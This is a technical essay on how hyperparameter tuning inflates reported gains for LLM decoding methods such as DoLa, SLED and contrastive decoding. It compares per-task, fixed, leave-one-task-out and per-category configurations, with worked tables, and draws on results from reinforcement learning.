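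Held-out validation removes the optimism, because the observed score on questions not used to choose the setting equals $\mu(c_t,t)$ on average. It does not remove the adaptation gain, because $c_t$ still differs from task to task. A paper can therefore validate properly and still report a gain that depends on per-task tuning. For example, Chuang and colleagues' two-fold validation removes the optimism from choosing DoLa's layer bucket but leaves in any adaptation gain.

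Such a score is acceptable as long as readers know what it measures. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for applied researchers, describes nested validation, in which an inner round of testing chooses the settings and an outer round scores the result. The outer round evaluates the procedure for choosing settings rather than one model fixed in advance. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines its target as the expected score on fresh data of the rule "tune with this budget, then deploy what comes out". A baseline with nothing to tune is the special case in which the rule always returns the same configuration.

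### How much luck is worth

Selection optimism depends on how much a score can vary by chance. When two decoding methods are tested on the same questions, only the questions that one gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference between their scores. Sun compared sampling at T = 0.3 with greedy decoding on TruthfulQA's 817 questions and found 114 such questions.

If neither method is truly better, each of the 114 is a fair coin toss that adds or subtracts one question. The standard deviation of the total is √114, or 10.7 questions, and 10.7 out of 817 is 1.3 pp. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give the general formula. With $n$ questions, a share $q$ on which the two disagree and a true difference $\Delta$, the variance of the measured difference is

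$$\frac{q-\Delta^2}{n}$$

Now suppose a method has several configurations, all exactly as good as greedy decoding. Each one's measured difference from greedy is a random draw around zero, and the researcher reports the largest. The average of the larger of two independent draws is easy to work out, since it lies above their mean by half the distance between them. For a standard normal distribution, that comes to 0.56 standard deviations. For more draws the value has to be computed numerically, and multiplying it by 1.3 pp gives the expected lead over greedy:

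| Configurations tried | Expected maximum, in standard deviations | Expected lead over greedy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 pp |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.7 pp |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.3 pp |
| 9 | 1.49 | 1.9 pp |
| 16 | 1.77 | 2.3 pp |

Two settings with three values each make only 9 configurations, and two with four values each make only 16. Most of the increase comes from the first few configurations. Going from one to four adds 1.3 pp, while going from nine to sixteen adds only 0.4 pp. A common approximation for the expected maximum of $K$ draws, $\sqrt{2\ln K}$, is far too high for searches this small. Hu and Tang point out that it gives 1.67 for four draws, where the correct value is 1.03.

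Luck on this scale can't explain the 12 to 17 pp that DoLa added to the original LLaMA models' combined score on open-ended TruthfulQA, but it can explain smaller gains. If someone tries nine configurations on the test questions, the best can be expected to beat greedy decoding by about 2 pp even if none of them has any real effect.

Selective reporting can also inflate the score of a single configuration, if its author reports the result only when it beats the baseline. The positive half of a normal distribution centered at zero has an average of 0.80 standard deviations, so a useless method reported this way will show an average lead of about 1.0 pp. The inflation is larger for methods that lower the score. Hu and Tang calculate that when a change is truly one standard deviation worse than the baseline but measures better, the measurement overstates its effect by 1.53 standard deviations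 on average. With the figures above, such a method lowers the score by 1.3 pp but appears, on average, to raise it by 0.7 pp.

The number of questions matters more than the number of configurations. If the share of disagreements stays the same, chance variation shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so every lead in the table roughly doubles on a 200-question subset. *Hyperparameter Optimization* (2021), a review of tuning methods, states that for any learning algorithm, the bias from choosing the best setting grows with more tuning, less data and a noisier estimate of performance.

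Hu and Tang also measured the effect. They had Qwen language models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions, kept each rewrite that scored higher on a selection set, and then tested the models on 600 separate questions. The final selection score exceeded accuracy on the separate test by 13 to 20 points with 16 selection questions and by 1 to 5 points with 256. These loops reuse the same questions over many rounds, so the figures don't apply to a single grid search. But prompt wording is also a setting, and researchers often revise it this way.

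### Settings that resemble one another

The table assumes that the configurations' results are independent, but they are never fully independent, partly because each has the same greedy run's score subtracted from it. If greedy decoding scores low on these questions by chance, every configuration looks better.

Let every pair of differences have correlation $\rho$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Each difference is then a shared part with variance $\rho\sigma^2$ plus a part of its own with variance $(1-\rho)\sigma^2$. Choosing the largest can exploit only the configurations' own parts, because the shared part raises or lowers all of them together and averages zero. With $\kappa_K$ for the expected maximum of $K$ independent standard normal draws, the expected lead becomes

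$$\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}\;\kappa_K$$

When answers are scored right or wrong, two configurations that both score differently from greedy decoding on a question must score the same as each other. If each differs from greedy on 114 questions and neither is truly better, $\rho$ is the fraction of those 114 that the two have in common.

| Disagreements in common | ρ | Best of 2 | Best of 4 | Best of 9 | Best of 16 |
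|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 114 | 0 | 0.7 pp | 1.3 pp | 1.9 pp | 2.3 pp |
| 57 of 114 | 0.5 | 0.5 pp | 1.0 pp | 1.4 pp | 1.6 pp |
| 103 of 114 | 0.9 | 0.2 pp | 0.4 pp | 0.6 pp | 0.7 pp |
| All 114 | 1 | 0 pp | 0 pp | 0 pp | 0 pp |

Even two unrelated configurations would have about 16 of the 114 in common by chance, so the top row is an upper bound. In Hu and Tang's experiments, rival rewrites of a prompt did not share 44–60% of the error variance, which puts $\rho$ between 0.40 and 0.56. Neighbouring contrast strengths, such as 0.4 and 0.5, probably overlap more than two prompt rewrites do, while a low and a high layer bucket may overlap less. Anyone with the per-question results can count the overlap directly.

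Real differences between configurations also reduce the optimism, because the best score then partly reflects true quality. Suppose four configurations differ in true quality with a standard deviation of 1.3 pp, the same as the noise, and the noise is independent. By Hu and Tang's formula, the best-scoring one will measure about 1.9 pp above the average configuration. Half of that gap is real and the other half, 0.95 pp, is luck, compared with 1.3 pp of luck when all four are equally good. A configuration far behind the others adds almost nothing to the optimism, since it has no realistic chance of scoring best.

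In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated how far the top model's score overstates its true performance on 14 benchmarks with public leaderboards. The estimate was 3.86 pp on LiveBench's instruction-following test, which has 50 tasks, and 0.09 pp on WildBench, which has 988. On SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test with 500 tasks, it was only 0.90 pp, much less than one would expect from its 173 entries, because most of them never had a realistic chance of ranking first. Xu and colleagues checked their correction for this overstatement by choosing the leader on half of each benchmark's tasks and scoring it on the other half. The leader's score fell by 2.38 pp on average, and the correction reduced that error to 0.73 pp.

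### A better method can come second

Adaptation gain does not depend on luck. In the next example, the scores are exact, as if each benchmark had an unlimited number of questions. Method A has two settings, each suited to a different task. Method B scores the same on both tasks whatever its settings.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 65 | 65 | 65 |
| Method A, first setting | 70 | 60 | 65 |
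| Method A, second setting | 60 | 70 | 65 |
| Method A, tuned per task | 70 | 70 | **70** |
| Method B | 67 | 67 | **67** |

With per-task tuning, A ranks first, B second and greedy decoding last, but with a fixed configuration, B ranks first and A ties with greedy decoding. Neither validation nor more questions would change this, because A does score 70 on each task with the right setting.

A user who can tune for each task should therefore prefer A, and one who has to keep a single configuration should prefer B.

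The ranking under fixed settings also depends on the mix of tasks, which a simple average hides. If more than 70% of the questions come from the first task, A with its first setting overtakes B. At 80%, A scores 68 overall and B scores 67. An equal average treats every benchmark as equally important, which rarely matches the mix of questions users actually ask.

### Sensitivity as a second score

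Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, has had this problem for longer. Its algorithms have many hyperparameters, which researchers often tune separately for each environment (simulated task). In *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, Adkins, Bowling and White (2024) proposed reporting the gap between tuned and fixed scores as a separate measurement.

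Rewards in different environments have different scales, so Adkins and colleagues first normalise them. In each environment, they take the results of all the algorithms and configurations and set the 5th percentile to 0 and the 95th to 1:

$$\Gamma(c,t) = \frac{s(c,t)-p_5(t)}{p_{95}(t)-p_5(t)}$$

An algorithm's sensitivity is the tuned score minus the fixed score, both computed from the normalised values:

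$$\Phi = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \max_c \Gamma(c,t) \;-\; \max_c \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \Gamma(c,t)$$

By the inequality above, $\Phi$ is never negative, and it is zero for a method with one configuration.

To compare algorithms, Adkins and colleagues draw a performance-sensitivity plane, with sensitivity on the horizontal axis and the tuned score on the vertical axis. A reference algorithm sits at the centre, and a diagonal line with a slope of one runs through it. The fixed score is the tuned score minus the sensitivity, so all points on the line have the same fixed score as the reference, and points above the line have a higher one.

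They tried this on PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used learning algorithm, and six variants that normalise some of its internal quantities. Supporters had recommended several of the variants as ways to make tuning easier. The test covered every combination of five values for each of four hyperparameters, or 625 configurations, in five simulated environments where a jointed body learns to move. Each algorithm ran 200 times with each configuration in each environment, for more than 4.3 million runs in all.

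| Tuned score, relative to the reference | Sensitivity | Best fixed score | PPO variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | Lower | Higher | None |
| Higher | Higher, but by less | Higher | Normalising advantages within each small batch |
| Lower | Lower, and by more | Higher | None clearly |
| Higher | Higher, and by more | Lower | Two ways of scaling advantages by percentiles |
| Lower | Higher | Lower | Compressing the value targets |

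An advantage is PPO's estimate of how much better an action is than what the program would ordinarily do. All three variants that normalise advantages raised both the tuned score and the sensitivity. Judged by tuned scores alone, all three are improvements. When one configuration must be used for every task, only normalisation within batches improves on plain PPO, and the two percentile methods do worse. Compressing the value targets may have raised sensitivity slightly, and normalising the program's observations had little clear effect.

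Tuned scores and sensitivity don't have to rise together. *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2026) uses the same two measures on another family of algorithms. One variant, SAC-λ-R, reached a clearly higher tuned score than the original at about the same sensitivity. Adkins and colleagues' result is therefore a reason to check for the trade-off rather than assume it.

Sensitivity also doesn't measure how much work tuning takes. Two methods can have the same $\Phi$ even if one needs a single hyperparameter tuned for each task and the other needs a dozen. Adkins and colleagues therefore add a second measure, the smallest number of hyperparameters that a user must tune per environment to reach 95% of the fully tuned score.

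### What carries over to decoding methods

The same formula applies. It requires only a score for every configuration on every benchmark. Someone who has tuned each benchmark over the same grid of configurations already has those scores, but a reader can't recover them from a paper that reports only the best score for each benchmark.

The plane is simpler when greedy decoding is the reference, because greedy has zero sensitivity and no method can lie to its left. Methods then differ from greedy in the way that matters only by lying above or below the diagonal. In the example with methods A and B, using percentage points instead of normalised scores, B lies 2 points directly above greedy. A lies 5 points up and 5 to the right, exactly on the diagonal, which again shows that A's whole lead is adaptation gain.

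Normalisation is a poorer fit because benchmark accuracies are already percentages, and a decoding method may have only two or four configurations, too few for meaningful percentiles. Rescaling could also make noise look like sensitivity to the configuration. DoLa's scores with the two halves of Llama-3.1-8B's layers were only 0.3 pp apart on open-ended TruthfulQA, and normalising over just those two results would stretch that gap across almost the whole scale. With unscaled averages, however, a metric that varies widely, as MC2 does, can outweigh all the other benchmarks in the choice of the fixed configuration. Percentage-point differences from greedy decoding, reported for each benchmark as well as on average, are easier to check.

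The source of chance also differs. A reinforcement learning run depends on random numbers, and averaging 200 runs removes most of that variation. Greedy token selection, as in DoLa, should give the same answers each time, so learning about questions outside the benchmark requires testing more questions rather than repeating the run.

This matters because $\Phi$ is biased upwards when the scores are noisy. The fixed configuration wins on an average over all the benchmarks, which is steadier than any single one, so its score contains less selection optimism than the tuned score does. With $T$ equally large benchmarks and no true difference between the configurations, the tuned score will still exceed the fixed score, on average, by

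$$\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}\;\kappa_K\left(1-\frac{1}{\sqrt{T}}\right)$$

Suppose a method has nine equally good configurations, and their measured scores on each of four benchmarks vary independently with a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points. Choosing the best configuration for each benchmark will, on average, give a mean score about 1.0 point higher than choosing the single configuration with the best mean. The method will then seem sensitive to its configuration when it isn't. Measuring both scores on questions that were not used to choose the configurations avoids this problem.

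The choice of tasks affects $\Phi$ in both fields. Adkins and colleagues warn that someone could make an algorithm look robust by adding easy environments where every configuration does well. Likewise, adding two benchmarks on which method A scores the same with either setting would halve its gap, from 5 pp to 2.5 pp.

PPO's results are no evidence about decoding, but there is some direct evidence that decoding methods have the same kind of gap. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Thorough Examination of Decoding Methods in the Era of LLMs*, compared the two protocols on tasks that included coding, mathematics, translation, summarising and continuing a text. They divided each score by the best that any method reached on that dataset, and averaged the results. Fixing the configuration cost these methods:

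| | Llama2-7B | Llama2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature sampling | 11.59% | 3.90% |
| Contrastive decoding | 9.42% | 3.35% |

Temperature sampling was competitive with the best methods on Llama2-7B when Shi and colleagues tuned it for each dataset. FSD, which steers the model away from repeating earlier text, ranked in the top three both with per-dataset tuning and with a fixed configuration.

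A comparison restricted to truthfulness benchmarks might find smaller losses, because Shi and colleagues' tasks favor very different temperatures. On continuing news articles, greedy decoding, the limit of a low temperature, scored 40.1, while the best temperature scored 95.4. On other tasks, low temperatures often gave the best results. The smaller losses on the chat model also suggest that configuration has less effect after instruction tuning.

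A method can also use one configuration per family of tasks, which is a middle option between one per benchmark and one for everything. *PMO-Dock* (2026), a benchmark for designing drug-like molecules, compares settings chosen for a category of tasks with the best settings for each task. For some methods, both choices scored nearly the same, so a user could reuse settings tuned on similar targets. A decoding method might likewise have one configuration for short factual answers and another for long reasoning. Chuang and colleagues explained DoLa's two buckets in roughly this way. The user would then need to recognise which family a question belongs to, but wouldn't need labelled examples from the exact task.

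The fixed score can also mislead, because $S_{\text{fixed}}$ is the score of the best single configuration, which can only be identified from the results on all the tasks. *Tunability* (Probst, Boulesteix and Bischl, 2018) shows the effect of this for six standard machine-learning algorithms on 38 datasets, with performance measured by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. For elastic net, a type of regression, tuning per dataset added 0.024 to the score of the best shared configuration. When the shared configuration was chosen on nine-tenths of the datasets and tested on the rest, tuning added 0.037. For a nearest-neighbour classifier, tuning added 0.006 in both cases. Choosing the fixed configuration with hindsight can therefore make a method look less dependent on tuning than it will be on a new task.

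## Choosing one configuration for all tasks

Choosing the fixed configuration after seeing every result gives a higher score than committing to one beforehand, as Probst and colleagues found with elastic net. An experimenter designing a fixed-configuration test therefore has to decide first where the configuration comes from, and then what it covers, whether it may differ between models, how to combine scores from different benchmarks, and what to write down before the test starts.

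### Four sources for the configuration

Suppose a contrastive decoding method has four possible contrast strengths, and its authors recommend λ = 0.5. These invented figures are differences from greedy decoding in percentage points:

| λ | TruthfulQA | StrategyQA | GSM8K | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | +1 | +2 | +1 | +1.3 |
| 0.5 (authors' default) | +3 | +2 | 0 | +1.7 |
| 0.75 | +5 | +3 | −1 | +2.3 |
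| 1 | +7 | −1 | −4 | +0.7 |

An experimenter could use the default, tune on one task and use the result on the others, or take the λ with the best average over all three. In leave-one-task-out selection, the experimenter instead picks, for each benchmark, the λ with the best average on the other two and scores it on the one left out. Leaving out TruthfulQA makes 0.25 the best choice, which then scores +1 on TruthfulQA. Leaving out either of the other two makes 0.75 the best choice.

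| Source of the configuration | λ | TruthfulQA | StrategyQA | GSM8K | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors' default | 0.5 | +3 | +2 | 0 | +1.7 |
| Source task (TruthfulQA) | 1 | +7 | −1 | −4 | +0.7 |
| Best average | 0.75 | +5 | +3 | −1 | +2.3 |
| Leave one task out | 0.25, 0.75, 0.75 | +1 | +3 | −1 | +1.0 |
| Per-task tuning, for comparison | 1, 0.75, 0.25 | +7 | +3 | +1 | +3.7 |

Most users will run the default configuration, and it requires no tuning. But a comparison of defaults also measures how well each method's authors chose their settings, which they may have done on the same benchmarks. For example, in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) ran several algorithms that learn to act from recorded data, first with the original authors' recommended settings, or the closest available, and then with tuned ones.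 Across 49 datasets, the algorithm IQL overtook BCQ only after tuning.

The results of a configuration tuned on one source task depend heavily on the task. Tuning on TruthfulQA gives λ = 1, which averages −2.5 on the other two benchmarks. Tuning on GSM8K gives λ = 0.25, which averages +1.5 on the other two. The source task's own score is tuned, so it belongs in a separate column, not in the average.

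The best average is the fixed score $S_{\text{fixed}}$ defined earlier, which involves some hindsight. Leave-one-task-out selection removes that hindsight, and its score can't be higher than the best-average configuration's on any benchmark. For example, the configuration chosen without GSM8K has at least as high a total on the other benchmarks as the best-average configuration. If it also scored higher on GSM8K, it would have a higher total over all the benchmarks, which is impossible because the best-average configuration has the highest total.

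Leave-one-task-out selection doesn't produce a single configuration to recommend. One sensible use is to recommend λ = 0.75 and give +1.0 as a rough estimate of the gain on a new task. With three benchmarks, the estimate is very rough because each configuration is chosen using only two of them. It is also too optimistic if the benchmarks overlap. For example, TruthfulQA's multiple-choice and open-ended forms use the same questions, so the two forms should be left out together.

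### A baseline tuned on arithmetic

SLED (self logits evolution decoding) compares the final layer's raw scores with those of earlier layers, then uses the comparison to shift the final scores. According to *Decoding Uncertainty* (2025), its main settings are the number of top tokens it compares and the evolution rate, which controls the size of the shift.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Model Generation*, used SLED as a baseline for their own method. For each of five models, they tried six combinations of the two settings on GSM8K, then used the chosen one on the other benchmarks too. These are SLED's differences from greedy decoding in percentage points. LongFact asks for long factual answers, and its score combines accuracy with the number of facts.

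| | GSM8K (source task) | StrategyQA | TruthfulQA, combined | LongFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.7 | −0.4 | −0.5 | −6.9 |
| GLM-4-9B | +0.8 | +0.9 | −14.2 | −3.4 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.4 | −0.1 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.8 | +0.1 | +1.3 | −0.9 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | −1.4 | +0.2 | −2.6 | −0.3 |

SLED beat greedy decoding on the source task for four of the models, but only by amounts that chance could explain. For those four, the reported GSM8K score is the highest in the search, and the search seems to have used the test questions (Llama-3.1-8B's 56.71% matches 748 correct answers on the 1,319 test questions). For DeepSeek-V2-Lite, Zhang and colleagues used a combination that scored 68.99, although another scored 70.43. They say they weighed accuracy against correct syntax, which may explain the choice.

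SLED may have lost on TruthfulQA and LongFact because settings chosen for arithmetic don't suit factual questions, or because SLED doesn't help these models on factual questions with any settings. Only a search over settings on TruthfulQA could distinguish these explanations. Until someone runs one, the GLM-4 result is much stronger evidence against SLED with these settings than against SLED as a method.

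A fixed value that works well enough for one model can also greatly lower another's score. In the search, raising the evolution rate from 2 to 3 lowered Llama-3.1-8B's GSM8K score from about 57% to 37%, but lowered Gemma-2-9B's by only about 2 percentage points.

### What to hold constant, and for which model

The configuration should cover every item on the earlier checklist that belongs to the method, from the layer range to the repetition penalty. DoLa can use a penalty of 1.2 while greedy decoding uses none, as long as each method keeps its setting on every benchmark. Prompts and output limits belong to the task, so they can differ between benchmarks, but all methods should use the same ones within each benchmark.

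Users nearly always know which model they are running, so it is reasonable to allow one configuration per model. There is some evidence that they need it. Shi and colleagues searched contrast strengths from 0.1 to 0.9 and found these to be the best on GSM8K:

| | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

Compressing the 13B chat model to 4-bit precision changed its best strength from 0.7 to 0.1. Shi and colleagues conclude that larger models need their own settings. But they don't report scores for the other strengths, so some of the best strengths may have beaten the others by one or two questions.

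A library that ships a single default for every model needs a stricter test that uses the same configuration across all models and tasks. Layer ranges then have to be expressed as fractions of the model's depth, such as "the lower half", because layer 16 is halfway through a 32-layer model but only a fifth of the way through an 80-layer one.

### Putting scores on one scale

To find the configuration with the best average, the experimenter has to add up scores from benchmarks of very different difficulty. If configuration P helps on an easy benchmark and configuration Q helps on a hard one, the scale used for the scores can determine which has the higher average.

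| | GSM8K | Natural Questions | Average gain over greedy | Average after dividing by the best score | Average rank score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 80 | 10 | 0 | 92.3 | 0 |
| P | 82 | 10 | **+1.0** | 93.5 | **0.33** |
| Q | 80 | 11.5 | +0.75 | **98.8** | **0.33** |

P wins if scores are compared in percentage points. Q wins if each score is expressed as a percentage of the best score on that benchmark, because 1.5 points is a large share of 11.5 and 2 points is a small share of 82. P and Q tie on rank score, which is the share of all results on a benchmark that are lower than the given result. Ranks also have the drawback that a lead of 0.1 points counts as much as a lead of 10.

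Omi and colleagues use a fourth scale, on which a random policy scores 0 and the policy that generated the data scores 1. The natural equivalent for a question-answering benchmark sets guessing at 0 and a perfect score at 1. A rise from 60% to 65% would then be a tenth of the available range on the two-option version of TruthfulQA, where guessing scores 50%, but a twentieth on TriviaQA, where guessing scores almost nothing.

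Percentage-point gains are the easiest to interpret and a reasonable default for accuracy scores. How the benchmarks are weighted also matters. MC1, MC2 and MC3 come from the same answers to the same questions, so entering them as three benchmarks gives TruthfulQA's multiple-choice test triple weight.

### A large comparison on Llama 2

The comparison by Shi and colleagues is still the main large study of decoding methods with tuned and fixed settings, though it is partly dated because its main models are from the 2023 Llama 2 family. They tested 14 methods on Llama2-7B and Llama2-7B-Chat. Both models did coding (HumanEval and MBPP), mathematics (GSM8K), summarising (XSUM and CNN/DailyMail), commonsense questions (CommonsenseQA and StrategyQA) and text continuation (Wikinews, Wikitext and Book). The base model also translated in four directions, for a total of 14 datasets, while the chat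 model also wrote biographies for FActScore and followed instructions for AlpacaEval, for a total of 12.

Each method has two average scores, given as percentages of the best score on each dataset. The first uses the best configuration for each dataset, and the second uses the single configuration with the best average.

| Method | Configurations tried | Llama2-7B, tuned → fixed | Llama2-7B-Chat, tuned → fixed |
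|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 1 | 78.5 | 87.9 |
| Beam search | 2 (widths 4 and 8) | 81.0 → 80.7 | 96.4 → 95.0 |
| Diverse beam search | 4 (width and number of groups) | 79.3 → 76.5 | 95.8 → 95.5 |
| Contrastive search | 6 (0.1–0.6) | 94.5 → 91.9 | 91.6 → 89.7 |
| FSD | 6 (0.1–0.6) | 96.7 → 94.3 | 95.0 → 91.4 |
| FSD-d | 6 (0.1–0.6) | 97.5 → 94.8 | 93.5 → 91.0 |
| Contrastive decoding | 5 (0.1–0.9) | 92.9 → 83.5 | 92.8 → 89.4 |
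| DoLa | 2 (lower or upper half of the layers) | 89.9 → 86.3 | 75.0 → 73.3 |
| Temperature sampling | 9 (0.1–0.9) | 95.4 → 83.8 | 95.0 → 91.1 |
| Top-p sampling | 5 (0.8–1) | 80.6 → 79.7 | 91.8 → 89.6 |
| Top-k sampling | 5 (5–100) | 74.7 → 71.8 | 91.8 → 89.4 |
| η-sampling | 5 (0.0003–0.004) | 71.4 → 69.6 | 91.5 → 88.9 |
| Mirostat sampling | 4 (2.5–5) | 67.7 → 64.9 | 88.7 → 86.3 |
| Typical sampling | 4 (0.2–0.95) | 75.7 → 74.2 | 92.4 → 90.9 |

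Beam search follows several probable continuations at once, and diverse beam search keeps groups of these continuations different from one another. Contrastive search avoids tokens whose representations in the model are similar to those of earlier tokens. FSD-d is a variant of FSD that matches exact word sequences. The last five methods draw at random from a restricted set of tokens.

The losses already given for temperature sampling and contrastive decoding were by far the largest of any method on Llama2-7B. FSD-d ranked first and FSD second on that model with both per-task tuning and a fixed configuration. DoLa lost 3.6 points but moved up from sixth place to fourth, because temperature sampling and contrastive decoding lost more. Diverse beam search went from slightly above greedy decoding to slightly below it.

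The best settings for each dataset explain the largest losses. The best temperature was between 0.1 and 0.4 on 11 datasets, and 0.8 or 0.9 on the three text-continuation datasets. The best fixed temperature, 0.6, was not the best on any of these 14 datasets. The best strength for contrastive decoding was similarly split, at 0.1 or 0.3 on ten datasets, 0.7 on StrategyQA and 0.9 on text continuation. FSD's best penalties covered a narrower range, from 0.1 to 0.5.

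Text continuation also dominates the averages. Its metric, MAUVE, measures how closely a set of generated texts resembles human writing, and greedy decoding does very badly on it because the base model repeats itself. Recalculating the tuned averages without those three datasets changes the picture:

| Llama2-7B, tuned | All 14 datasets | Without text continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 78.5 | 92.7 |
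| DoLa | 89.9 | 90.1 |
| Temperature sampling | 95.4 | 95.1 |
| Contrastive decoding | 92.9 | 95.3 |
| FSD-d | 97.5 | 98.0 |

DoLa's 11-point lead over greedy decoding comes entirely from text continuation. On the other 11 datasets, it is about 2.5 points behind, even when the better half of the layers is chosen for each dataset. The published tables don't show how much the losses from using fixed settings would shrink without text continuation, because Shi and colleagues report the fixed-setting scores only as averages.

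The fixed settings are the ones with the best average over the evaluated datasets, so a user who had to choose a temperature beforehand could have done worse than 83.8.

The study also provides little evidence about truthfulness. Only FActScore measures factuality directly, as the share of correct facts in biographies of 500 people, and it was run only on the chat model. Beam search scored highest at 47.8%, contrastive decoding scored 46.1% and greedy decoding 44.7%. DoLa scored lowest at 36.4%. Shi and colleagues found that DoLa often failed to end its answers properly on the chat model, which probably explains much of its low score. DoLa's small loss from fixing the layers on that model, 1.7 points, is therefore not a reason to recommend it.

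Anyone who wants to reuse the contrast strengths should convert them first. Shi and colleagues multiply the strong model's scores by 1 + β and subtract β times the weak model's. Dividing by 1 + β leaves the order of the tokens unchanged, so in the notation used here

$$\lambda = \frac{\beta}{1+\beta}$$

Their strongest setting, β = 0.9, is only λ = 0.47, less than half the strength that Li and colleagues used.

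The losses may well be smaller on current models. On GSM8K, the standard deviation of scores across the 14 methods was 23% of their average with Llama2-7B, 12% with Llama2-70B and 2% with the 70B chat model. The choice of method mattered less as the models improved, and the choice of settings probably mattered less too.

### A formal procedure from reinforcement learning

Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*, turned best-average selection into a procedure with four steps:

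1. Run every configuration a few times in every environment.
2. Convert the results to rank scores, as in the example with P and Q.
3. Pick the configuration with the highest average.
4. Run that configuration many more times in every environment, and report the new results.

The last step removes the luck from the reported score. It is affordable because only one configuration needs the extra runs.

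To test the procedure, Patterson and colleagues ran four algorithms in six simple environments, 250 times with each configuration, and treated the results as the algorithms' true performance. They then simulated 10,000 papers by drawing small samples from these runs. With only three tuning runs per configuration, every simulated paper that followed the procedure correctly ranked the algorithms by average performance across the environments. Simulated papers that tuned separately for each environment, also with three runs, got the ranking wrong 47% of the time in Acrobot and 54% in Cliff World. With 30 runs, the error rates were still 22% and 14%.

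That comparison slightly favours the procedure, because an average over six environments is easier to get right than a ranking in one. Patterson and colleagues accept that they give up reliable conclusions about individual environments. But fixing the configuration also showed that DeepQ, an algorithm that looked reliable when tuned for each environment, did worse than random behaviour in two of the six when run with its best single configuration. An average can hide such a failure, so researchers should report the score on each benchmark beside it.

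They also simulated papers that chose the configuration on two random environments and tested it on all six. The ranking of the algorithms varied widely from paper to paper, even with 100 tuning runs per configuration. More runs could not help, because the variation came from which environments each paper tuned on. The ranking in a decoding comparison with a single source task could likewise depend on which task was chosen.

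Rerunning a deterministic decoding method on the same questions gives the same scores, so a fresh test of the chosen configuration needs new questions. An experimenter could split every benchmark in half, choose the configuration with the best average on the first halves, and report its scores on the second halves. TruthfulQA's reported score would then be based on 395 of its 790 pairs.

### One configuration for each category

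*PMO-Dock*, the molecule-design benchmark, has 25 tasks in three categories: finding molecules that bind to a protein, improving a given molecule, and finding molecules that bind to one site but not to a similar one. Developers may tune as much as they like on 11 validation tasks, then freeze one configuration per category for the other 14. Scores in the three categories have different units, so the benchmark never averages across them to pick a configuration.

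Its makers used the validation tasks to compare three ways of choosing one configuration. The first two columns use leave-one-task-out selection, over either all the other tasks or only those in the same category. Higher scores are better, and scores are comparable only within a category.

| | Chosen on all other tasks | Chosen within the category | Best for each task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturn, finding molecules | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
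| Saturn, selective binding | 2.59 | 3.98 | 3.98 |
| ChemLlama, selective binding | 4.23 | 4.09 | 5.81 |
| ChemLlama, improving a molecule | 9.52 | 8.99 | 10.47 |
| GenMol, improving a molecule | 9.39 | 9.44 | 10.13 |

Tuning by category gave Saturn nearly all the benefit of per-task tuning, but it didn't help ChemLlama. On molecule improvement, GenMol scores higher than ChemLlama with category settings and lower with per-task settings, although the uncertainty ranges are wide enough for chance to explain the reversal. The selective-binding category has only two validation tasks, so the category configuration for each came from a single source task.

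For decoding methods, multiple-choice scoring would be a natural third category alongside short answers and long reasoning. The experimenter has to define the categories before seeing results, because with enough categories, using a separate configuration for each one becomes per-task tuning again.

### Objections to fixing the configuration

Someone who builds a tool for a single known task has no reason to care how the method performs on other tasks. If that person has labelled questions to tune on, per-task tuning is the right protocol, and a fixed-configuration score would understate how well the method can perform on their task. The comparison should still score the method on held-out questions and report how many labelled questions the tuning used. This objection to fixed-configuration evaluation doesn't apply to a general chatbot, whose users ask for a fact in one message and a calculation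 in the next.

A more technical objection to a single configuration is that multiple-choice scoring and free generation may need different contrast strengths. Contrastive decoding affects a freely generated answer only if it changes which token ranks first at some step, but in multiple choice it changes the score of every token in every answer, and these changes add up.

Suppose a true and a false answer begin with different tokens. These are made-up natural logarithms of their probabilities:

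| | Strong, first token | Weak, first token | Strong, whole answer | Weak, whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answer | −1.20 | −1.61 | −12 | −20 |
| False answer | −0.69 | −1.20 | −11 | −14 |

In multiple choice, the true answer scores −12 + 20λ and the false one −11 + 14λ, so the true answer scores higher when λ exceeds 0.17. When the model writes its own answer, it has to choose the first token of the true answer, which requires a λ of about 1.26. Using a single value such as 0.5 for both formats would therefore correct the model's multiple-choice answer but not its written one.

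This is a good argument for using one configuration per format, but a poor one for using one per benchmark. It also counts against choosing a configuration on multiple-choice questions and then using it to generate text, as Chuang and colleagues did for DoLa on TruthfulQA. If only one configuration can be used, free generation is the better format for choosing it, because most users want generated text.

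### Deciding what the test is for

These protocols are all legitimate for some purpose. They go wrong when someone reads the result as the answer to a different question.

| What someone wants to know | Protocol |
|---|---|
| How well can this method do on my task, if I have labelled questions? | Per-task tuning, scored on held-out questions |
| What will I get if I install it and change nothing? | Authors' default |
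| Can I tune on the data I have and use the result elsewhere? | Source task, with its own score reported separately |
| Does any single configuration work well on all of these tasks? | Best average, scored on new questions |
| What should I expect on a task nobody has tuned for? | Leave one task out |
| What if I can recognise the type of question but not the exact task? | One configuration per category |

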